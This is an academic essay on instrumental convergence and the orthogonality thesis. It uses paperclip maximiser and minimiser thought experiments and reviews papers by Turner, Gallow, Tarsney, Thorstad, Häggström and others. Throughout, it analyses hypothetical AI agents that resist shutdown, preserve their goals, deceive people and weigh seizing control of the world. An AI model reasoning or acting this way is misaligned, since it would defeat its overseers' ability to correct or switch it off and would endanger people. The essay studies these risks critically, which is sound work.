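In two 2008 papers, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems were likely to have certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted it. Bostrom, who turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012, disliked the word because it suggests an urge. Nobody feels an urge to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

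Bostrom's thesis is that certain intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Each of these would clearly help a maximiser. A minimiser has to find and destroy the paperclips that already exist, in desk drawers, shipping containers and landfill, and stop people from making more. For this it needs sensors, transport, furnaces, energy and some control over the people who own wire. It also has to avoid being switched off before it finishes, because the factories would continue making paperclips.

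Both agents also have a reason to guard their goals, the same one Gandhi had for refusing the pill. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. That may be true of rationality, but the two paperclip agents, by definition, take whichever action scores best by their present utility functions. Changing their own goals is also an action, and it would score badly, so both would refuse.

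People who imagine bargaining with a maximiser look for a humane plan that would also serve its goal. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* gives the example of keeping people alive as trading partners. This would produce fewer paperclips than taking people apart and building specialised machines from their atoms, and the agent would keep looking until it found that better plan. For a minimiser, the humane plan might be a worldwide ban on paperclips. Somebody could always repeal the ban, so the minimiser would prefer a world in which nobody was able to make a paperclip. Both agents therefore have a reason to attack people, the maximiser because it can use their atoms and the minimiser because they are the only known makers of paperclips. An attack would be risky for either agent, though. A minimiser that attacked and lost would leave its enemies free to make as many paperclips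 as they liked, so a weak one might settle for the ban.

### A goal with a floor

The maximiser can always use more matter, whereas the minimiser can never get below zero clips. One might therefore expect the minimiser to finish its work and stop. Suppose it has melted every paperclip it can find, but thinks there is a 1% chance that a forgotten store still holds 1,000. The expected number remaining is

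0.01 × 1,000 = 10

A strict minimiser will go on searching as long as it has nothing better to do. Say a search would find the store nine times out of ten if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the store exists drops to

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.001

and the expected number of clips drops to about one. A second fruitless search brings it down to about a tenth of a clip. Each search is worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before, but none brings the expected number to zero.

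Bostrom made the same point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. An agent content with 99% confidence would already have stopped in the example of the forgotten store. But a maximiser content with 99% confidence that it had made a million clips would stop too, so stopping depends on whether the agent is ever satisfied, not on whether it wants more clips or fewer.

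Because the number of paperclips cannot fall below zero, the two agents may respond differently to shutdown. If nobody was left to make paperclips, a minimiser might let itself be switched off, since this would not lead to more paperclips. It might even prefer to be off if its own workshops were the last machines able to bend wire. A very strict minimiser would first consider whether another species might one day evolve and make paperclips, and it might leave something behind to prevent this. A maximiser in the same world would have reason to stay on, because it could still make more paperclips.

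The floor also affects which gambles are worth taking. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people left to themselves would make another 10¹⁵ clips and that a maximiser with control of everything could make 10²⁰. People offer to settle by promising the maximiser 10¹⁵ clips and the minimiser that there will never be more than a million. Each agent can accept or try to seize control of the world. If the maximiser fails, it gets no clips, and if the minimiser fails, people make their 10¹⁵.

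The maximiser should fight if its chance of success is above 10¹⁵/10²⁰, or one in 100,000. The minimiser should fight only if its chance of *failure* is below 10⁶/10¹⁵, or one in a billion, because the settlement already gives it almost everything it could want. The minimiser's threshold is this low only if it trusts people to keep their word. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that they will break the promise and make 10¹⁵ clips, it should fight whenever its chance of failure is below about 1%. Still, an agent that wants fewer of something can be much easier to satisfy than one that wants more, which is easy to miss in the informal case for instrumental convergence.

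### Ten ways for things to end

The paperclip example may be unusual, so we can use a small model with a random goal to find out how often two agents with opposite goals would both resist shutdown.

Suppose that there are ten possible end states, one of which is "switched off". An agent ranks them in a random order, with every order equally likely and no ties. It can bring about any of the ten with certainty and at no cost, so it chooses the one at the top of its list. It accepts shutdown only if "switched off" comes first, which happens in 1 case out of 10, and avoids it in the other 9. The reversed agent chooses the state at the bottom of the same list, so it too avoids shutdown in 9 cases out of 10. Both avoid it unless "switched off" comes first or last, which leaves 8 cases out of 10. With other numbers of end states, the results are:

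| End states | A given agent avoids shutdown | Both it and its opposite do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | never |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| 100 | 99/100 | 98/100 |

The symmetry objection is strongest in the first row, where shutdown and one other outcome are the only options and exactly one of the two agents will accept shutdown. The objection weakens as the number of options grows, because an agent accepts shutdown only if it ranks shutdown above every other outcome, and most outcomes rank somewhere in the middle.

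A paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser can both have reason to avoid being switched off. If people would go on making a moderate number of clips without the agent, the maximiser could get more clips by staying on, and the minimiser could get fewer. Shutdown is best for the minimiser only when the world would contain no more clips without it than with it, as in the empty world.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, being off is a single outcome. If the agents could choose freely among ten states and were off in five of them, each would avoid shutdown only half the time, and both would avoid it in 2 cases out of 9. The model also assumes that resisting costs nothing and always works, and that the agent can pick any end state it likes, but few agents are so powerful. Finally, it assumes that goals are random, whereas designers might deliberately build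 a machine that ranked obedience to its operators first.

### Counting rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result of this kind. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on it.

The theorem models the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action moves the agent, perhaps partly by chance, from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent wants as much reward as possible over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent comes to care only about its average reward in the long run. The theorem is about optimal policies, which are rules for acting that do at least as well as any other.

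Turner and colleagues work out what "most" goals would favour by taking a reward function, listing every way of redistributing its rewards among the states, and counting how many of these arrangements favour each option. Imagine an agent that can turn left and be switched off for ever, or turn right into a corridor that leads to two rooms, either of which it can stay in for ever. It cares only about the long run, so the corridor's reward doesn't matter. If the three final states carry rewards of 5, 2 and 1, there are six ways to arrange them. Turning left is best in the two arrangements where being off has the reward of 5, and turning right is best in the other four.

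The proof takes any arrangement in which "off" is best and swaps its reward with that of the first room. The first room is now best, so the agent should turn right. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. Arrangements in which the second room is best also favour right, and the swap produces none of these, so a strict majority favours right.

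The same reasoning applies with more rooms. If there are at least three places where an agent could stay for ever, agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular one. They might still pass through a given place on the way to another, but an agent that is permanently off can't go anywhere else, so they tend to avoid that state altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, turning left takes the player straight into a ghost, while other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although very few resemble the game's usual score.

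The swaps never turn rewards of 5, 2 and 1 into −5, −2 and −1, because they exchange outcomes without reversing any signs. The theorem therefore does not compare an agent with its opposite, but it does hold for every reward function, including the reversed one. With rewards of −5, −2 and −1, "off" has the highest reward, −1, in two of the six arrangements, and the agent turns right in the other four, as before. We have to count separately how often an agent and its opposite both turn right. They do so only when "off" has the middle reward, which happens in two of the six arrangements and agrees with the second row of the table.

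Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average over many reward functions of how well the agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being switched off has a power of ½, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in the better of two places has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Reversing every goal, by changing each reward r to 1 − r, changes neither figure, because 1 − r has the same distribution as r. On this measure, a state is as powerful for agents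 with randomly chosen goals as it is for agents with the opposite goals.

The theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but people who build machines do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues concede this, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proof covers optimal agents that can fully observe a finite world. They expect the main conclusions to extend further, but have not proved it. They proved the result about avoiding shutdown in an idealised environment, but only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

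### Sampling desires

Gallow's model suits the maximiser and the minimiser better because it treats a goal and its exact opposite as equally probable from the start. He found three biases that his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, would have in her choices even if her desires were random. One is the bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The other two concern decisions with several stages.

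In one such decision, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, all equally likely to be her favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that the first is not her favourite, in which case she waits. This matches the model of ten end states, with the first prize in place of shutdown. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, Sia tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later.

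Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two outcomes, *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose *a*. She may care about the change itself, so "*a* with new desires" counts as a third outcome. If all three are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times out of three, because keeping them leaves two of the three outcomes open to her.

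Neither bias is a wish to survive. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, since only one takes the safe option immediately. So if she chooses a plan at the outset and sticks to it, she will probably play.

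The bias towards certainty can overturn the result of the ten-state model. Suppose shutdown leads to one particular world for certain, while each of nine other acts leads to any of a hundred worlds with equal probability, and no two acts share a world. If Sia's desires for all these worlds follow the same normal distribution, the value of shutdown to her varies ten times as widely as the value of any other act. Shutdown then comes out best about 44% of the time and worst about 44% of the time. Either Sia or her opposite would therefore accept it in about 88% of cases, and both would resist in only 12%, so the symmetry objection is nearly right in a world like this.

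If the assumption is reversed, so that each of the nine other acts has a certain result and shutdown could lead to any of a hundred worlds, shutdown is best for each agent only about one time in 400, and both agents resist in more than 99% of cases. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the world is more predictable with the agent or without it. Gallow suggests that protecting Sia's life might leave more to chance if she is a very novel and disruptive agent. But an agent with enough control over the world could make its own plans turn out as intended, and shutdown would hand the future back to people, who are not very predictable.

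In a LessWrong discussion of a draft, Gallow said the obvious objection was to how he spread probability over Sia's desires. He had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, trying to be charitable to the thesis, and he asked critics which one they would prefer. The challenge is reasonable, because anyone who calls power-seeking likely needs such a distribution. His results refute the idea that random desires favour survival and resources in every decision. But we can't tell from them how often a real superintelligence would face decisions where random desires do favour these things, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over decisions.

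### More options, whatever the goal

Some positions are better for both paperclip agents. Suppose an agent could bring about from position A everything it could bring about from position B. Then A is at least as good as B for any agent that maximises expected utility, whether its utility function is U or −U, because from A it can still bring about whatever it would have chosen in B. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney proves that if A extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers A.

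Tarsney applies the weaker form to survival. An agent that stays on could choose to do nothing, which would give it the same outcome as being off. Staying on therefore never leaves it worse off, and usually leaves it better off. The minimiser in the empty world gains nothing by staying on, so it is indifferent to being switched off. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation, since people might react very differently to an idle superintelligence than to one that no longer exists, for example by bombing the idle one.

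This is a better reply to the symmetry objection than counting goals, because it applies to each agent separately and does not depend on which goals are common. But real choices rarely take this form. Someone who moves to the capital for a powerful job gives up the option of a quiet life in the country. Most of an agent's choices would also close off some possibilities while opening others.

Tarsney proves that in some of these cases no general ranking by power can predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do. In his example, there are n possible outcomes and the agent chooses between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the others equally likely, or it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Take n = 10 and consider two agents:

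| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9 | 3/12 |

The first agent dislikes only one outcome and wants to rule it out, while the second likes only one outcome and wants to make it more likely. Each agent's goal is the other's reversed, plus a constant that doesn't affect preferences, so in this case agents with opposite goals want different kinds of power.

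The paperclip agents differ in much the same way. On a scale from zero to 10²⁰ paperclips, nearly every future that people would recognise is close to zero. The maximiser finds almost all of these futures about as bad as possible and wants the power to bring about the rare one full of paperclips, while the minimiser finds them nearly perfect and mainly wants the power to prevent that one. This explains why the minimiser was much more willing to accept the settlement.

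Whatever its goal, an expected-utility maximiser can do no better than to have absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining something close to absolute power, and that most of these agents will be tempted to seek it unless they would have to give up a great deal to do so or their other prospects are already very good. The theory is much less informative about agents that live among many rivals of similar strength.

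More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Most people would probably defer to a minimiser about paperclips, but they would object if it took control of the world's steel.

### How much power is enough

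An agent may have a use for power without pursuing it. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. David Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. Tarsney, writing partly in response to Thorstad and Gallow, claimed only to have vindicated part of the thesis.

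Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate. "Goal realization" is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic goal pursuit" is the claim that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Predictions of disaster depend on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support only weaker ones. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

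The paperclip agents have no such scruples, since each has only one goal. Thorstad's objection therefore applies only to agents with mixed goals, which are much more plausible than a pure maximiser or minimiser. He asks how badly wrong their goals would have to be to make them dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. One of the more serious faults he describes is "rapid swamping", in which an agent could achieve so much of some other goal that the gain would outweigh whatever value it places on human control.

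Reversing a goal can change whether it swamps an agent's other concerns. Suppose each paperclip agent also cares about people and counts humanity's permanent disempowerment as a loss equal to 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser could still gain by taking over, because it could make 10²⁰ clips. The minimiser could prevent at most about 10¹⁵, the number people would otherwise make, so it would leave people in charge.

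But the minimiser's restraint depends on what it expects people to do. If it thought they might build a paperclip maximiser, leaving them in charge would risk 10²⁰ clips being made. A chance of more than one in a thousand would outweigh its concern for people, and it would then have the same reason to take over as the maximiser has.

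## The objection that an intelligent agent would reject a pointless goal

So far, the maximiser and the minimiser have never questioned whether paperclips are worth pursuing. Many people find this the least believable part of the story. They argue that an agent able to outwit every government on earth would surely notice that its goal was pointless and adopt a better one. If they are right, no highly intelligent agent could remain a maximiser or a minimiser for long, and the orthogonality thesis is false.

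### Discovering what is worth doing

The objection usually rests on moral realism, the view that some things are right or worth doing regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can argue that an agent capable of taking over the world would need to know a lot of mathematics, which is largely about things no instrument can detect. It would also need to know what is possible and what is not, for example that there can be no married bachelors. If general reasoning leads to abstract truths like these, it should lead to moral truths too. The agent would discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not and, being rational, would pursue happiness.

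To a realist, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine someone who reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which they deny, and a few such people exist. We would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, because it could apply its general reasoning there as well as anywhere else. The realist can also point out that evolution shaped our instincts to spread our genes, yet people have reasoned their way out of some of them, such as the tendency to condemn whatever disgusts us. A machine trained to make paperclips might outgrow its training in the same way.

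Aaronson found it odd that the maximiser in the usual story masters moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never uses it to question its own goal. He accepted that such an agent was possible, but denied that its possibility was trivial.

Even if moral realism is true, it is doubtful that great intelligence would lead to moral knowledge. Good reasoning removes contradictions from a set of beliefs, but the remaining beliefs could still be false, just as the events in a novel can be consistent without having happened. In science, observations show that many consistent theories are false, but it is hard to see what observation would count against the view that only paperclips matter. A realist could therefore think that an agent with this view was objectively mistaken and still doubt that more intelligence would correct the mistake.

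The philosopher Derek Parfit described a preference that seems irrational but involves no factual mistake, in an example Bostrom quotes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

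Parfit thought that being indifferent to one's own pain on future Tuesdays was irrational in itself. If he was right, being rational involves more than pursuing whatever one happens to want. A critic can add that caring only about paperclips is just as arbitrary, and that a fully rational agent would have neither attitude.

Bostrom answers that he deliberately stated the thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" in a richer sense. Parfit's man may be irrational and still be intelligent, since he could be superb at prediction and planning and could skilfully arrange all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might plan perfectly but lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

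Unlike the paperclip maximiser, the man in Parfit's example also works against himself. On Monday he is glad to have booked the Tuesday operation, but on Tuesday he wants to put it off. A paperclip maximiser has the same goal every day. The comparison therefore supports the critic only if the man's indifference is irrational because it is arbitrary, and not because it makes his preferences conflict over time.

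A critic can also use the paperclip minimiser to argue that the maximiser's goal is arbitrary, since a maximiser that reflected on its goal would find no more reason to want many paperclips than to want none. This might trouble an agent that was unsure whether paperclips were good. But the maximiser never adopted its goal for a reason, so discovering that there isn't one doesn't give it grounds to change the goal. Similarly, someone who prefers coffee to tea can agree that preferring tea is just as reasonable and still order coffee.

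### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different complaint. They argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". They set out the case like this:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
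- Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The claim about control concerns general intelligence, the broad ability people have, but to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis concerns what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but an argument that switches between two senses of a word is invalid. For example, feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it does not follow that feathers cannot be dark.

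They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can ask whether their goals are any good. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this was a waste of time and stop. A superintelligence should be at least as good at this kind of reflection.

If "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence, the claim about control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, play board games better than any human and threaten nobody. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about the world beyond the board. It could become dangerous only if it inferred that it might win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. An adult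 playing chess with a small child does the same by letting the child win, because an enjoyable game matters more than victory. They also contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligent Go player that can reason about things beyond the game would not also ask whether winning matters. They list thoughts the player is supposed to have, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also list thoughts it apparently cannot have, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find the line between the two lists arbitrary.

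One could reply that no one can reflect on goals, because "maximise paperclips" is no better or worse a goal than "minimise paperclips". The orthogonality thesis would then hold even for general intelligence. But Müller and Cannon think this reply would leave people who warn about AI with little to say. They could call human extinction bad by their own standards, but they could not discuss the matter with somebody who welcomed it.

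Müller and Cannon think that capable instrumental systems could still do great damage if people designed or used them badly. They also admit that they may have missed a better version of the argument.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He could think of hardly any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Moral reasoning can serve one too, since a maximiser that needed people's trust would benefit from understanding their ethics.

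Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which an intelligent agent might go on acting on a bad goal. They found all four implausible, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström considered each possibility separately:

| Possible explanation | Is it right? |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence can do any thinking that people can |
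| It can reflect on them but would not | Unclear for final goals, and perhaps dependent on its design |
| It would never revise them after reflecting | Nearly right, with exceptions for some threats and bargains |
| It would revise them but not act on the new ones | No, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

The defence of the thesis therefore depends mainly on the claim that agents who reflect on their final goals rarely revise them. Häggström supports this claim with the reasoning from the example of Gandhi and the pill. A maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would still compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to.

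The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't rise above this narrow standard and use a more fundamental one. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to do that. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what the critic doubts.

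His answer about the two lists of thoughts is more convincing. An agent may be able to consider whether a claim is true without being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, including every thought on the lists. But greater intelligence can make some conclusions harder to reach. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

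Häggström suggests that the Go player may be unable to reach some of the moral thoughts because they too are false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, other things being equal. This reading is strained, since a superintelligent agent would know that people who praise honesty are not talking about Go. His argument is stronger when he gives the moral claims a meaning that doesn't depend on the agent's goal. The Go player could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments many times over, or that it would leave less pleasure in the world. It would accept these facts, but they would not affect what it did, because its goal is to win at Go.

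Häggström compares the maximiser's single-mindedness with that of a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose. He also denies that people show superior intelligence when they change their goals. He suggests that they may do so because they are confused about what they want, which makes them easier to influence. This is not quite fair to people, as someone who gives up a cruel ambition after thinking about its victims doesn't seem confused.

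### Agents that have reason to change their goals

One exception in Häggström's table is a maximiser that a more powerful AI has captured. The captor wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's source code, so the maximiser can't pretend to have changed its goal. If the maximiser adopts the captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

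If the maximiser has a probability p of escaping by refusing, and could then make 10²⁰ clips, refusing is worth p × 10²⁰ clips and obeying is worth 10¹⁷. By the same calculation as before, it should refuse if p is above one in a thousand. Häggström adds that the example works under the two standard theories of rational choice but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer theory partly meant to protect agents from blackmail. A captor could put similar pressure on a minimiser by threatening to build the heap unless the minimiser changed its goal.

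Häggström had already discussed many such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, written with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy. The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser of human-level intelligence that expects its programmers to turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was strong enough to resist them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later adds the flourishing of humanity as a third part. It also makes its code easier to read, so that people can see the change is real. Because of these changes, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes able to do so.

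The paper identifies three conditions that explain most such changes to an agent's utility function. The agent must expect the change to have good results, as judged by its old utility function. It must care how other agents will treat it. And those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function, or they would have no reason to treat it differently. An agent that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would probably never make such a change.

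Whether this violates the orthogonality thesis, as the title claims, depends on how one reads the thesis. The paper calls the thesis strong if almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and weak if each combination is possible in at least one environment. (Arbital draws a different distinction, based on whether holding a goal adds any difficulty.) A more intelligent agent understands game theory better, so among powerful rivals its intelligence may affect which goal it ends up with. But the paper accepts that the full thesis holds for an agent with no rivals. Its examples therefore count only against the strong reading, and Bostrom had already listed social reasons for changing one's goals among his exceptions.

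These cases don't help the moral realist either. The agent gives up its goal because it expects this to lead to more paperclips, not because it has decided that paperclips are pointless.

However, they reveal a gap in the idea that an agent will protect its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both rewrite themselves to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would produce ten billion paperclips and ten billion thumbtacks, and surrender would produce no paperclips and thirty billion thumbtacks. With half weight on each, war is worth ten billion and surrender fifteen billion, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now wants as few paperclips as possible, although it agreed to both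 changes and each was reasonable by the goal it had at the time.

It could have prevented this by making the first change on the condition that any later change must also serve its original goal. But that would make it a less reliable ally, since the thumbtack maximiser would have to worry that the paperclip maximiser might abandon thumbtacks as soon as doing so led to more paperclips.

### Moral knowledge without moral motivation

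Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis against two objections. One is that whatever makes a mind good at reasoning in general also makes it good at reasoning about ethics. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jews whom the regime had driven out. The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more developed version of the objection, drawing partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

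Dung replies that the thesis concerns an agent's goals, not its skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and answer every question about what it ought to do without caring about the answers. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will usually have no reason to adopt a more moral one.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects moral skill alone to produce moral goals. It is less clearly a reply to Railton if responding to moral considerations includes being moved by them. His claim would then be about which goals a system acquires as it learns to think. Dung points out that Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral, so his view is strictly compatible with the thesis. It would still weaken the case for AI risk.

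A critic might add that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung replies that we could count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as people's final goals, and nobody revises these. But this leaves out most of what people live for. Someone who loses their faith may stop wanting something they had wanted for its own sake for decades. Dung's other reply, that people and AI systems may differ in this respect, is more plausible. The thesis does not require human intelligence and human goals to be independent.

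### What moral internalism implies

The other objection Dung considers comes from metaethics, the study of what morality is. It combines three claims: that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that knowing them would motivate it. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The third claim is a form of moral internalism, and whether the objection succeeds depends on which form is meant.

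Dung defines strong internalism as the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have a reason or some motivation to do it. Many philosophers accept only a conditional form, which applies to people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. The conditional form does not threaten the orthogonality thesis, because a paperclip maximiser might not meet the condition. Even when a moral judgement motivates an agent, other motives may outweigh it.

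Dung argues that even strong internalism would not settle the matter in the critic's favour. His example is the amoralist, who understands morality perfectly well in theory but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could be like this, but they think that such a professor would not be sincere in saying that killing is wrong. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so their view does not rule out the existence of such a superintelligence.

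Internalism conflicts with the thesis only if it holds that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it, a view Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism". On this view, if a paperclip maximiser understood morality as well as we do, it would be motivated by it. According to Arbital, most internalists instead believe roughly that when someone calls an act right, part of what they mean is that it motivates them. A paperclip maximiser is no counterexample to this belief, because it need not call anything right.

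Internalists of any kind are a minority among specialists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Only some of them would accept the universalist form of internalism. The survey doesn't show who is right, but it suggests that nobody should rely on the objection to keep an AI safe.

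Häggström doubts that all three claims in the Tall Order are true, but he thinks we should give the combination some probability. Someone who gave it one chance in five, and thought it would remove the danger, should reduce their estimate of the risk by a fifth. Even this reduction may be too large, because if the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, a superintelligence that obeyed it might convert all matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also accept that human extinction might be the best outcome ethically, although they don't advocate this view.

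### What the agent would lose

Much of this dispute is about whether an agent could know that its goal was pointless, not care, and still be just as capable. Arbital lists several ways a universalist internalist could respond to the idea of a paperclip maximiser. Some of them change how the agent is described without making it any less powerful. One could refuse to call it intelligent, even while it was enclosing stars in machinery to collect their energy, or insist that it didn't "truly understand" morality, even if it predicted everything that people would say on the subject.

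A more substantial response is that the agent must have some defect that also limits what it can do. Such a defect would have to show in its performance. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its paperclips, but an agent that makes paperclips while knowing they are pointless need not get any prediction wrong. It could even predict which moral arguments would persuade people to let it build more factories. Good chess players often admit that chess doesn't matter, and play no worse for it. People who come to think their work is pointless do often become bad at it, but usually because they would rather be doing something else, and a paperclip maximiser has nothing else it would rather do.

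A paperclip maximiser that chooses actions only by the number of clips they lead to doesn't need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that its goal is pointless. It can have nearly every thought on Müller and Cannon's lists, agree with many of them, and still build the factory. The critic would have a better case against strong orthogonality, in Arbital's sense, if every paperclip maximiser needed such a blind spot.

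The agent's goal may not always be clear enough to pursue just by forecasting the number of paperclips. An agent with new technology would have to decide whether a clip made of plastic counted as a paperclip, or one too small to hold any paper. Forecasting cannot settle this, because the number depends on what counts. The agent needs to refine its idea of its goal, which is closer to the reflection that Müller and Cannon have in mind. Perhaps an agent flexible enough to do this well would sometimes reason its way to a different goal. A designer could prevent this with an exact definition of a paperclip, but an agent that had learned its goal from examples might not have such a definition.

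Morality might also affect how an agent pursues its goal without changing the goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, a LessWrong post, finds the argument from Hume strong for final goals but weak for how an agent pursues them. This could be true of an agent that had learned rules of conduct as well as a goal, but not of a pure maximiser, which judges its methods only by the number of paperclips and would lie or kill whenever it expected this to produce more.

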